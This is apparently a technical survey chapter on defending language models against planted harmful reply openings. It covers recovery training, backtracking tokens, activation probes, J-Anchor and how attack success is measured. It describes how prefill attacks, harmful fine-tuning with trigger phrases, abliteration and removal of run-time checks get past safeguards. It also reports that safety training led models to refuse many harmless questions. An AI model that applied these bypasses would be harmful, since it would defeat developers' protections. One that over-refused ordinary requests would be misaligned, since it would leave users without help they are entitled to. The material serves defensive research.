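An image editor can't go that far, because its customers need to upload photographs with holes for the model to fill. If a photograph shows a character that has been erased from the model, most of the character is there before the model fills the hole. A check on the upload can catch this, and a check on the finished picture can catch what the model adds. As with the inpainting scores, though, a check on the whole picture doesn't separate the model's contribution from the customer's. A service that wants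 to block all pictures of the character may not need that distinction, but a developer testing an erasure method needs to score the filled region separately.

Video models that animate a supplied first frame present a similar problem, because the frame fixes the subject and style and the later frames have to follow from it. A video model has more opportunity to depart from the planted content, since a character can walk out of shot, but sudden changes would also spoil legitimate clips. The experiments on erased concepts above used still pictures, mostly from Stable Diffusion 1.4, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to video.

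Other defences act during generation. *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) builds several representations of an unwanted concept and uses them to steer the image away from it. This steering can act on an image that someone else started, whereas an edit to the meaning of "church" may have no effect if the word never appears in the prompt. The steering would have to be strong enough to break up an existing shape, which should be easier early on, while $a_t$ is small and the layout is still faint.

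Someone who downloads a model can leave out the steering and the checks on uploads and results. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the parameters, but the methods of changing them that best resisted planted pictures also did the most damage to everything else the model does.

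## Training on replies that begin badly and end well

A text model with published parameters needs protection that nobody can simply leave out. The most direct protection against planted openings is to train the model on harmful requests whose replies start with part of a harmful answer and then turn into a refusal. An aligned model seldom refuses after such an opening without this training, so it has something to learn from these examples.

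Qi and colleagues use an extreme case to explain why such examples are needed. Safety training could stop a model from giving a harmful answer by ruling out only the first token. Anyone who planted that token would then get the rest of the answer.

### Which tokens carry the loss

A *safety recovery example* consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$. The training software takes the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer, puts the refusal straight after them and raises the probability of the refusal. It mixes these examples with ordinary requests $x'$ and good answers $y'$, so that the model stays useful:

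$$\max_\theta \;\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. For the film club's chatbot, one recovery example might look like this.

| Part | Text | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Request | How does the film end? | No |
| Planted opening | In the last scene, the detective | No |
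| Refusal | Sorry, I can't give away the ending. | Yes |

The network processes all three parts, but the planted words serve only as context. If they counted towards the loss as well, the first term of the objective would become

$$\log p_\theta(h_{\le k}, r \mid x) = \log p_\theta(h_{\le k} \mid x) + \log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})$$

and the extra term would teach the chatbot to start spoilers. The lesson would be a strong one, too, because training pushes hardest on words to which the model gives a low probability.

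The example is nonsense because the sentence about the detective stops abruptly and an apology begins. Someone has to construct such text deliberately.

### Teaching Llama 2 to stop

In 2024, Qi and colleagues tried this on the chat version of Llama 2 7B with only 256 recovery examples. They planted nothing in half of the cases, so the model also trained on ordinary refusals, and chose $k$ at random between 1 and 100 in the other half. The ordinary data came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, with answers written by the original Llama 2 to preserve the model's existing behaviour. They set $\alpha$ to 0.2.

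The table gives the attack success rate when they planted the start of a harmful answer.

| Planted tokens | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The trained model's predictions also differed more from the base model's in the later part of harmful answers, where the original model's had barely differed. Some attacks that don't plant text in the reply also became less effective. An automated search for text to add to the request succeeded on 19.0% of AdvBench requests, down from 65.6%. Generating replies under many different randomness settings and keeping the most harmful one succeeded on 11.3% of HEx-PHI requests, down from 54.9%. Both attacks depend on getting the model to start its reply without refusing, so they work less often on a model that can still refuse later.

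Extra refusal training can't explain the result. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same model on refusals from the same data without planting anything, planting 50 tokens at test time still succeeded about 80% of the time.

### The cost in harmless requests

The training seemed to make the model only slightly less useful. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, Llama 2's win rate fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. But a general test of helpfulness can miss the most likely side effect, which is refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous.

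In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) looked for that effect when they used recovery training as a baseline for their own method. They asked each model 50 questions from XSTest and scored its conversation out of 10 on another benchmark, MT-Bench.

| Model | XSTest answered, before | XSTest answered, after | Conversation, before | Conversation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
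| Llama 2 7B | 72% | 30% | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 98% | 26% | 6.4 | 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98% | 40% | 6.8 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 94% | 98% | 7.0 | 4.8 |

Three of the five models became nearly useless on these questions, although all five still answered at least 95% of everyday instructions. Gemma 2 9B's clean result may only mean that the training had little effect, since its average ASR under six conventional jailbreaks fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%. Qwen2.5 14B is a better counterexample because its ASR fell from 28.5% to 9.0% and it answered slightly more of the XSTest questions than before, though it got worse at conversation.

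These figures probably overstate how much over-refusal is unavoidable. The harmless half of Qi and colleagues' data contains plain instructions, which don't teach a model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resemble them. Coalson and Hong also trained their own models on helpful answers to 200 other XSTest questions, a step they consider critical, and those models answered between 46% and 96% of the test questions. Recovery training might cause less over-refusal if it included such examples.

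None of this measures false overrides, because XSTest has no planted text. The recovery examples always follow a planted opening with a refusal, and the ordinary examples have no planted opening. A model could learn from this that any reply with an odd beginning should end in a refusal. It would then wrongly refuse when, for example, a film club member asks it to finish a half-written review. Adding harmless openings that the model should continue would be a simple precaution.

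### A phrase or a judgment

A related worry is that the model learns to produce a stock phrase after certain kinds of text without getting better at deciding when to stop. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) give some reason to take this seriously in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. They compared an aligned model with its base version and picked out the 50 tokens whose probability differed most on harmful requests, including "I", "cannot" and "but". Raising the scores of these tokens throughout a reply from Qwen2.5-7B cut the rate of harmful answers from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens made almost no difference.

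They conclude that safety depends strongly on these few tokens, but the opposite experiment suggests a weaker conclusion. When they banned the 50 tokens, harmful answers rose only to 41.5%, so most of the safe replies stayed safe without the usual words. Stock phrases are enough to produce a refusal, but the model evidently has other ways to avoid a harmful answer.

Coalson and Hong's results also suggest that recovery training changes how the model works internally as well as its wording. With the refusal direction removed from its activations, Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 92.5% of requests before recovery training and 9.0% after it, averaged over two ways of finding the direction. The trained model no longer relied on that one internal signal to refuse. However, it also refused about three quarters of the harmless XSTest questions.

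A training set can discourage the stock phrase by making it wrong in half the examples. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) plants unsafe reasoning on harmful requests and overcautious reasoning on harmless ones, and *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) does the same in half of its training data. A model that always apologises will fail on the harmless requests. Both projects use reinforcement learning (see the section on backing out during generation), but supervised training could use the same kind of examples. The film club could plant "Sorry, I can't discuss" after a question about who directed the film and train the chatbot to go on and name the director.

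### Planting harm where the model is weakest

Qi and colleagues planted harmful text only at the start of a reply. Lyu and colleagues found that harmful text inside a refusal works just as well, and trained models to recover there too. For each example, they cut a refusal at 32 random points and added 50 tokens of a harmful answer at each cut. They then picked the cut where the current model most favoured harm over refusal, and trained the model to produce the refusal from there.

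The score for a partial reply $\tau$ compares the next $T$ tokens of the harmful answer with the likeliest of four short refusals $r_j$:

$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\log p(h_{\text{next}} \mid \tau) \;-\; \max_j \frac{1}{|r_j|}\log p(r_j \mid \tau)$$

Dividing by the number of tokens keeps a long text from scoring badly just for being long. Suppose after one cut, the chatbot gives each token of a spoiler a typical probability of 0.5 and each token of a new refusal 0.2. The score is $\log(0.5/0.2)$, or about 0.9. After a later cut, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.05, so the score is about 2.5. Training would use the later cut, where the chatbot is less likely to recover by itself.

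Lyu and colleagues used Llama 2 7B to compare this method with training on planted openings and training on plain refusals. The table shows the ASR for 50 and 100 planted tokens.

| Training | Opening, 50 | Opening, 100 | Inside a refusal, 50 | Inside a refusal, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 80.4% | 84.3% | 80.4% | 85.8% |
| Planted openings | 9.0% | 20.9% | 22.3% | 34.3% |
| Planted insertions | 11.0% | 21.2% | 3.4% | 5.9% |

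Lyu and colleagues describe the transfer from openings to insertions as poor. That seems harsh, since training on openings alone removed nearly three quarters of the successful 50-token insertions. Learning to stop after a bad opening clearly helps the model stop after a bad insertion, though training on insertions directly works much better.

Transfer in the other direction was better. The insertion-trained model resisted openings about as well as the model trained on them, and the small gap at 50 tokens is within the variation between runs. Results on the other models were less consistent. On Gemma 2 9B, insertion training did worse than opening training against 50-token openings, at 18.1% compared with 13.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two methods tied at 4.2%. A developer who can't predict where the planted text will appear would probably do best to train on both.

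The main comparison has no model trained on insertions at randomly chosen cuts, so it doesn't show how much the search for the worst cut contributed. In the tests on other attacks, the success rate of the automated search for text to add to the request fell from 34.5% for the original Llama 2 to 2.5%, but plain refusal training might have produced part of that drop.

Training at a single length is a clearer weakness. Every training example in this experiment had exactly 50 planted tokens, and attacks succeeded more often when the test used more. The increase was largest on Llama 3.1 8B after training on openings, where the ASR rose from 4.2% at 50 tokens to 20.6% at 75 and 29.0% at 100. Training on random lengths of up to 100 tokens, as Qi and colleagues did, is a sensible remedy, and Lyu and colleagues mention random lengths as a natural extension. But Qi and colleagues reported results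 only up to 40 tokens, and an attacker can plant several paragraphs.

### Practising on many openings

Varying the wording of the planted text is another way to stop a model from memorising a particular cue. In *INSEP*, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a pool of 86 openings that agree to help, ranging in tone from formal to curt and in format from plain sentences to headings and numbered steps. They drew a new opening for every harmful request at every training step, and used separate openings for the final test.

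This was one part of a larger defence from J.P. Morgan against abliteration, which edits a model's parameters to suppress refusals. The rest of the method makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along the direction that abliteration removes, and trains the model to keep its original refusals and helpful answers. Across eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, the average harm score after a planted opening fell from 0.339 to 0.036. The score runs from 0 to 1 and isn't an ASR, so it isn't directly comparable with the percentages above.

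Brugere and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B without the planted openings. The undefended model scored 0.101, the model trained without the openings scored 0.062, and the model trained with them scored 0.022. Roughly half of the improvement on this model therefore came from the rest of the method.

They then added the same openings to ReFAT, an earlier defence that trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is removed. The harm score fell from 0.532 to 0.199, which was still about twice the undefended model's score. Another defence, ART, already trains on harmful beginnings and scored 0.302. Training on planted openings can evidently help a great deal without making up for the damage that the other training does.

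The experiment also shows that a low harm score can mislead. When Brugere and colleagues removed the part of the training that preserves helpful answers, harm after planted openings fell further, to 0.010. But only 59% of the model's replies were coherent, and it refused 29% of harmless requests, up from 7%. Even with the full method, the worst of the eight models refused 22% of harmless requests, compared with 10% for the worst undefended model.

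The test openings were new to the models but not very different in kind. All were agreements to help, and some turned the request into a heading. In the FAR.AI study, agreement worked much less well than imitating a system notice, and imitating a model's own style worked better still on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. None of the training studies here tested text written to suit the particular model under attack. Their low attack success rates are good evidence about common openings and the starts of ordinary harmful answers, but a patient attacker would probably do better.

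### Spare refusal mechanisms

Coalson and Hong argue that current models "fail open": an attack can disable refusal altogether by suppressing a single internal feature. To fix this, they build several mechanisms that can each produce a refusal. Their method uses no planted openings, so it is a useful test of whether stronger refusals are enough.

Training runs in rounds. In each one, the software finds a direction in the network's activity whose removal stops the model from refusing. It then removes that direction, and all those found earlier, while training the model to refuse anyway. If $a$ is the network's activity at some point and the columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the directions found so far, the removal is

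$$a' = a - QQ^\top a$$

If the activity is $(3, 4)$ and the single refusal direction is $(1, 0)$, removing that direction leaves $(0, 4)$, and the model has to rebuild its refusal from that. After ten rounds on Llama 3 8B, Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions, and the model still gave harmful answers to only 1% of requests.

In the test of planted openings, each model received the first 5 to 25 tokens of a reply that agreed to the request. The average attack success rate over five models fell from 49.6% to 21.7%, but results varied widely between models. Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 14B stayed at or below 5.5% at every opening length, while Llama 3 8B complied between 83.5% and 87.5% of the time. Llama 3 8B alone accounts for about 17 points of the 21.7% average.

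Against conventional jailbreaks, the method worked best on Llama 3 8B, with an average ASR of 0.5%. A developer who tested only those attacks would have called that model the safest of the five. Kwon's experiments on attention suggest a possible reason it did worse against planted openings. If these openings work mainly through ordinary continuation, and not by suppressing a refusal signal, spare signals may not help unless they are strong enough to interrupt a sentence. That doesn't explain why three other models did so well. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on planted openings.

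*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) already combines the two ideas. It removes the refusal direction at random during training and adds examples in which a reply begins harmfully and ends in a refusal. In Coalson and Hong's tests, conventional jailbreaks had an average attack success rate of about 3% against this combination, but the five models answered only 34% to 72% of the XSTest questions.

### What later training undoes

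Anyone who can fine-tune a model may be able to undo its recovery training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned both versions of Llama 2 on 100 harmful answers, the attack success rate reached 88.9% for the original model and 55.2% for the recovery-trained one. When they paired the harmful answers with a secret trigger phrase, the rates with the phrase present were 90.9% and 80.0%.

Brugere and colleagues found even less protection. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning on Llama 3.2 1B, their own defence had a harm score of 0.717, compared with 0.727 for the undefended model. All seven defences they tested scored close to the undefended model, and four scored slightly worse. None of these methods does much to stop an attacker who has the model's parameters and modest computing power.

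Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, and recovery training looks more effective here. After Qi and colleagues trained the models to summarise conversations, the original answered 23.4% of harmful requests and the recovery-trained model 2.1%. But raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps achieved much of the same reduction without any recovery examples, keeping the original model at 3.8%.

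Someone who wants to preserve a model's refusals can also restrict the later training. Qi and colleagues penalised changes to the first five tokens of a reply, which held the original model's ASR to 4.6% after training on the 100 harmful answers. With the same penalty, the recovery-trained model's ASR was 5.2%, so combining the two methods did no better than the penalty alone. Wang and colleagues instead keep the model's confidence in their refusal tokens close to its original level. Their method kept the ASR on HarmBench between 13.5% and 29.5% when up to 10% of the training examples were harmful. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers could enforce either restriction because it runs the training, but someone training a downloaded copy can leave it out.

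## Backing out during generation

Recovery training teaches a model to refuse after a bad opening, but the opening stays in the reply. The film club's chatbot would still show a member "In the last scene, the detective" before it apologised. Some methods remove the bad text, while others monitor the reply as it is generated and redirect it.

### Deleting text and writing it again

An autoregressive model can't remove a token from its own sequence, but the software around it can decide which tokens reach the user. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) trained models to produce a special reset token once a reply had turned unsafe. The software then returned only the text after that token. After this training, Llama 3 8B gave unsafe replies to 1.5% of 1,033 harmful requests, compared with 5.2% after similar training without resets.

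The model reset in about half of its replies to these requests, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some resets were false alarms. Users waited about a second longer for the first word that stayed, and the system produced 12% less usable text per second. On tests unrelated to safety, the model almost never reset.

A full reset is wasteful when ten good paragraphs precede one bad sentence. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (RLBF; Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the model choose how much to delete. The model writes one special token for the kind of violation and another for the number of tokens to remove. If each word and full stop counts as one token, a reply from the film club's chatbot might look like this:

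| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Kept | The film follows a detective in a harbour town. |
| Deleted | The lighthouse keeper did it. |
| Command | Spoiler: delete the last 6 tokens |
| New text | The director shot it over a single winter. |

The deletion happens only in what the user sees. The network still has the spoiler in its context and continues from the full sequence.

Sel and colleagues made training examples by taking good answers from the model they were going to train and inserting a harmful passage where it fitted the surrounding text. They therefore knew exactly which words the model should delete, and the original answer supplied the continuation. In their published formula, the model's input stops before the inserted passage. Read literally, this would teach the model to delete good text, so the passage should presumably be included in the input but excluded from the loss.

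After training on 300,000 such examples, the model went through reinforcement learning on its own replies. A second language model, the critic, checked these replies for violations and set the reward.

| What the model did | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrote a safe reply without deleting anything | +1 |
| Deleted a harmful passage and continued safely and usefully | +1 |
| Deleted a harmful passage but continued badly | −0.2 |
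| Deleted a harmless passage | −0.5 |
| Wrote a harmful passage and deleted nothing | −1 |

The top two rewards are equal, so a model that writes a spoiler and then deletes it scores as well as a model that never writes one. Equal rewards are reasonable if nobody sees the deleted words, but they give the model little reason to avoid writing them.

Across five Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the attack success rate on ordinary harmful requests was 24% to 28% for the standard chat versions, 14% to 17% after the supervised stage alone and 1% to 2% after reinforcement learning. For attacks that introduce harmful material after a harmless beginning, the supervised stage cut the success rate from 68–81% to 3–6%, and reinforcement learning brought no further improvement. This difference makes sense because the inserted passages in the supervised data resemble planted text, while reinforcement learning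 gives the model practice with its own mistakes.

Sel and colleagues also ran an automated search for text to add to the request. It succeeded in under 5% of cases, even when it tried to suppress the deletion command as well. Scores on four tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most 0.3 points, which suggests needless deletions were rare, though the researchers don't report how often they occurred. Training each model took about 800 GPU hours.

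### When the text has already gone out

Deletion protects against harm only if the text hasn't left the service. Sel and colleagues suggest holding back a small buffer of recent tokens. At 50 tokens per second, a buffer of 100 tokens delays the reply by two seconds. If the model then deletes 150 tokens, the first 50 are already on the user's screen. An app can erase them, which may be enough for a stray insult. But an attacker's program can save every word as it arrives, so the attacker keeps the same text as if the model had overridden late and deleted nothing. A full reset has the same problem unless the service holds back everything the model might discard.

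Someone who controls the decoder, the software that picks each token and returns the text, can ignore the deletion command and read everything, or prevent the model from issuing it. When Sel and colleagues blocked the command, the attack success rate against one RLBF-trained model rose from 1% to 18%, close to the standard chat version's 24%. When they blocked it only in the middle of replies, the rate was 7%. The model had evidently learned to delete harmful text much better than to avoid writing it.

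### Practising on the model's own unsafe reasoning

A reasoning model can change course before it answers, without deleting anything. In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to recover from unsafe reasoning that it has just produced. They argue that recoveries copied from other models, or unsafe openings prepared in advance, cover only a small part of what can go wrong. The model's mistakes also change during training, and a fixed set of examples doesn't reflect those changes.

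As the model reasons about a training request, a separate guard model labels each token safe or unsafe based on the text so far. If two tokens in a row are labeled unsafe, the software cuts the reasoning at the first one and stores the shortened reasoning with the request. The store holds 256 cases and discards the oldest as new ones arrive. The model then trains by writing 16 continuations from a stored case.

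A continuation earns a reward of 1 if it ends in a safe answer to a harmful request, or in a safe answer to a harmless request that isn't a refusal. Otherwise it earns 0. The training compares each reward $r_i$ with the others from the same starting point:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If 4 of the 16 continuations recover, each recovery gets a score of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the recoveries and lowers the probability of those in the failures. If all 16 fail, the method skips the case because there is nothing to compare. This is a good reason to cut the reasoning early, while the model still recovers some of the time.

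The researchers used 3,000 requests, half of them harmless, and three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared Self-ReSET with ordinary reinforcement learning and with RECAP, the earlier method that plants unsafe or overcautious reasoning from a fixed set. The table gives the share of safe answers after planted unsafe reasoning.

| Model | Planted tokens | Untrained | Ordinary RL | RECAP | Self-ReSET |
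|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 50 | 13.7% | 31.3% | 38.9% | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 500 | 8.4% | 13.0% | 19.8% | 45.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 50 | 17.9% | 52.8% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 500 | 9.8% | 22.0% | 45.5% | 65.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 7.5% | 56.6% | 60.4% | 87.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 500 | 6.6% | 43.4% | 40.6% | 83.0% |

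These are large gains, but the test favors Self-ReSET because the planted text was the models' own unsafe reasoning, the kind Self-ReSET trains on. H-CoT, an attack that gradually works harmful intent into harmless-looking reasoning, is a fairer test. After Self-ReSET, the two DeepSeek models gave safe answers to only 23.5% and 37% of H-CoT requests, compared with 2% and 10.5% after RECAP.

The comparison supports only part of the claim about copied recoveries, because none of the tested models learned to imitate another model's recoveries. The two baselines that copied outside reasoning used examples that were safe from the start. RECAP trains the model to recover from planted text in its own words. The researchers reimplemented it because its code wasn't public, and they took its unsafe openings for every model from the original DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. For that model, both methods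 therefore used openings from the same source, yet Self-ReSET did far better, so who wrote the openings can't alone explain the difference. Fresher examples, earlier cutoffs or more frequent practice from bad starting points could all have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate them.

Self-ReSET caused few unnecessary refusals. On XSTest, the share of answered questions rose for two models and fell from 98.8% to 96.4% for Qwen3-8B. Conventional jailbreaks also became less effective. On one set of disguised requests, the share of Qwen3-8B's answers that were safe rose from 56.0% to 95.1%. Training took about 150 GPU hours per run, and the finished model runs without the guard.

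The guard still limits what the model can learn. In a check on 2,935 pieces of reasoning, 94.2% of the pieces it flagged were unsafe, but it missed 904 others, about a third of all the unsafe pieces. The precision was high largely because most of the sample was unsafe. The published figures imply that only about 340 pieces were safe, and that the guard flagged 104 of them.

A larger gap is that the reward depends only on the final answer. A model can write harmful instructions in its reasoning, refuse at the end and still receive the full reward, although Struppek and colleagues would count such a reply as a successful attack. Rewarding early recovery, or penalising unsafe text written after the restart, would address this.

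### Checking the reply as it grows

A service can also check an unfinished reply without retraining the model. *Any-Depth Alignment* builds on the finding that adding the markers used to open an assistant's turn brings out the model's assessment of harm. At regular intervals, the software makes a temporary copy of the reply and adds those markers to the copy. In the "rethinking" version, the model then continues the copy for up to 20 tokens, and the software ends the real reply if the continuation contains a refusal. The "probe" version applies a simple classifier to the model's internal activity at one of the markers, without generating any more text for the check.

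The researchers planted up to 2,500 tokens of harmful text, far more than most other studies. At 500 tokens, the undefended Gemma 2 9B refused at most 1.3% of requests across four benchmarks. Refusal rates were 47% to 61% with recovery training, 79% to 94% with rethinking and at least 99.7% with the probe. The probe also kept refusal rates close to 100% at 2,500 tokens on the other open models. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that still accepted planted openings, refused fewer than 25% of requests after 100 planted tokens. An approximation of the rethinking method raised this to at least 90% at every length tested. Recovery training did much worse here than in Qi and colleagues' tests, which used far shorter openings.

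The probe reuses what the network has already computed, so a check takes about 25 milliseconds however long the reply is. A separate guard model of similar size took nearly 500 milliseconds for a reply of 10,000 tokens. The model can still output some harmful text between checks, which ran every 25 tokens in the tests of conventional jailbreaks. The probe cut the average success rate of four such jailbreaks on Gemma 2 9B from 76.5% to 2%, but none of them was designed to fool the probe.

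### Restoring the signal from before the planted text

*Any-Depth Alignment* ends a reply that has gone wrong, while Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, try to keep the model inclined to refuse throughout. They measure the model's state at the marker for the assistant's role, which comes just before the planted opening, so the opening can't alter the measurement.

The researchers use a "Jacobian lens", which estimates how activity in the middle of the network affects the words the model may later produce. They use it to find directions associated with refusal words such as "sorry" and others associated with harm words such as "illegal". Each signal's score, $z$, is the number of standard deviations above its average on harmless text. As the network processed a planted opening, the refusal signal fell to the level for harmless requests, while the harm signal weakened but stayed detectable.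 This agrees with Kwon's finding that models detect the danger of requests they go on to answer.

J-Anchor acts only if the signals before the opening are strong enough. It then sets a target for each refusal direction $u_i$ and adds whatever is missing to the network's activity $h$:

$$z_i^\star = \rho \max\!\big(z_i^{\text{before}}, z_{\text{harm}}^{\text{before}}\big), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \|h\| \sum_i \sigma_i \max(0, z_i^\star - z_i)\,u_i$$

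Here $\sigma_i$ converts standard deviations back into the network's own units. Directions with a target of zero or less get no correction. Suppose a request for a spoiler gives a refusal score of 2 before the opening. With $\rho = 3$ the target is 6, so if the refusal score drops to 0.3 after "Sure, in the last scene, the", J-Anchor adds 5.7. The researchers set $\rho$ to 2 or 3, so the correction aims well above the original signal instead of just restoring it. Once the model begins writing its own text, J-Anchor corrects a direction only when its score falls below the original level.

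On three small open models, a standard planted opening succeeded on 54% to 89% of requests without a defence and on at most 3.8% with J-Anchor. With 500 planted tokens, it succeeded on 83% to 94% without a defence and on at most 2.5% with J-Anchor. J-Anchor was less effective at that length on a fourth model, Qwen3-8B, where the attack succeeded on 11.5% of requests in one benchmark. When the correction used random directions instead of refusal directions, the standard opening still succeeded on 49.5% of requests on Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that the refusal directions matter there. On Gemma 4, random directions cut the success rate to 0.3%, so almost any correction of this kind may stop an attack on that model.

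J-Anchor's false-alarm rate relative to the probe's depends on the judge. The table gives the share of harmless XSTest questions that each judge counted as refused.

| Model and judge | No defence | *Any-Depth Alignment* probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, WildGuard | 6.0% | 40.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, DeepSeek | 4.4% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, WildGuard | 12.0% | 60.4% | 16.0% |
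| Gemma 4 E4B, DeepSeek | 9.2% | 12.8% | 15.6% |

Yang and colleagues highlight the WildGuard results, in which J-Anchor does much better, but the second judge ranks the methods in the opposite order on both models. These figures don't cover false overrides. Yang and colleagues also trained new probes for these models because none were available.

J-Anchor doesn't require training the model further, but a developer has to calibrate it on harmless examples and choose $\rho$ for each model. It adjusts many layers while it is active, and the researchers don't report how much this slows the model. They also didn't test an attack designed against it. The obvious one to try is a disguised request, because J-Anchor never switches on if the model sees nothing dangerous before the opening.

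### Switching in a correction

*SafeRI* (Ma, Gu et al., 2026) works with models that take both pictures and text. At each step, a small classifier reads the network's activity and estimates whether the reply is about to become unsafe. If the estimate exceeds 0.8, the software switches on an adapter, a small set of extra parameters trained to steer the reply back to safety. The adapter stays on for eight tokens, or longer if the warning continues. It takes effect one token late, because the network has already computed the next prediction when the warning arrives.

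To train the adapter, the researchers cut unsafe replies just before the first risky token, then added a short passage changing direction and a safe continuation. This resembles supervised recovery training, except that the original parameters stay unchanged. Using the adapter selectively on Qwen3.5-9B raised the average safety score from 86.6 to 88.9 and lowered the general ability score slightly, from 67.9 to 67.6. Leaving it on throughout raised the safety score to 89.4 but lowered general ability to 60.4.

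In the researchers' analysis, SafeRI's adapter switched on during harmless text in 3.9% to 8.0% of cases. The analysis used safety benchmarks with mostly risky requests, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. On 20 harmful examples, replies took 18.7% longer with SafeRI than without it, even though they were shorter. The model produced 37% fewer tokens per second.

SafeRI did little against PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request. After ten attempts, the attack succeeded 24.1% of the time, compared with 25.3% without the defence. Ma and colleagues didn't test planted openings, which could be a particular problem because the classifier learned to recognise the moment just before a reply turns unsafe, and a long planted opening may already be past that moment. Scoring every planted token before generation starts would be a sensible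 addition.

### When someone else runs the model

None of the three run-time defences protects a model that an attacker runs, because the probe, J-Anchor's corrections and SafeRI's adapter all depend on extra software that the attacker can leave out. *Any-Depth Alignment* says so and recommends its method for services that control their own servers. Self-ReSET is the only method here that would keep its full protection when someone runs the downloaded model unchanged. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether that protection survives fine-tuning or abliteration, and earlier results for recovery training give little reason to expect that it does.

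Run-time checks are more useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune a model but runs the result itself. In tests on Gemma 2 9B with 100 planted tokens, 50 steps of ordinary instruction training cut a recovery-trained model's refusal rate from 90% to 10%. With the probe from *Any-Depth Alignment*, the refusal rate stayed above 99% after 1,000 steps. Even after fine-tuning on harmful answers, the probe stopped about 90% of these attacks. It was less effective against AutoDAN, an automated method for writing jailbreak prompts, whose success rate rose from 2% to 44% after the 1,000 steps of harmless training. The company would therefore need to test the probe again on each customer's version, using jailbreak prompts as well as planted openings.

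## Measuring how well a model overrides

A company that retests its model after every change needs a reliable measure of how well the model overrides planted text, but published measurements often disagree. For example, different teams' estimates of the template attack DIJA's success rate on Dream were far apart. Such gaps can come from choices testers make before they see any replies, such as how many attempts to allow, what text to plant and what to count as a success.

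### One attempt, one strategy or any strategy

Suppose a tester tries every strategy $a$ on every harmful request $r$, with several versions $v$ of each opening. In the scheme Struppek and colleagues used, a judge gives each reply a score $h$ between 0 and 1 for how much it would help someone do harm. An attempt succeeds if the score is at least 0.8:

$$S(r,a,v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h(r,a,v) \ge 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

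The average of $S$ over all attempts is the *single-attempt* rate. The *best-strategy* rate allows the attacker every version of one strategy and reports the strategy that does best across the whole set of requests $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{best}} = \max_a \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r} \max_v S(r,a,v)$$

The *any-strategy* rate counts a request if any version of any strategy worked:

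$$\text{ASR}_{\text{any}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{R}|} \sum_{r} \max_{a,v} S(r,a,v)$$

If one strategy works on two of four requests and another works on only one of the other two, the best-strategy rate is 50% and the any-strategy rate is 75%.

The number of attempts can matter more than anything else. If each attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

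$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 5% chance of success per attempt has about a 23% chance of succeeding at least once in 5 attempts and a 99.7% chance in 115, the number of attempts in the FAR.AI study. Even a perfect score on a small test therefore offers little reassurance against a persistent attacker. If 100 single attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 3%, and at that rate an attacker making 115 attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

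Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests are much easier than others. In the FAR.AI study, Llama 3.1 405B gave harmful replies to 23% of plain requests over five attempts, about what we'd expect if each attempt had a 5% chance of success. At that chance, the rate over 115 attempts would be 99.7%, but it reached only 67%. The 23% is slightly too high because it comes from the best of 23 groups of replies, but correcting for that would barely change the expected rate. The model must have answered some requests fairly often and others almost never.

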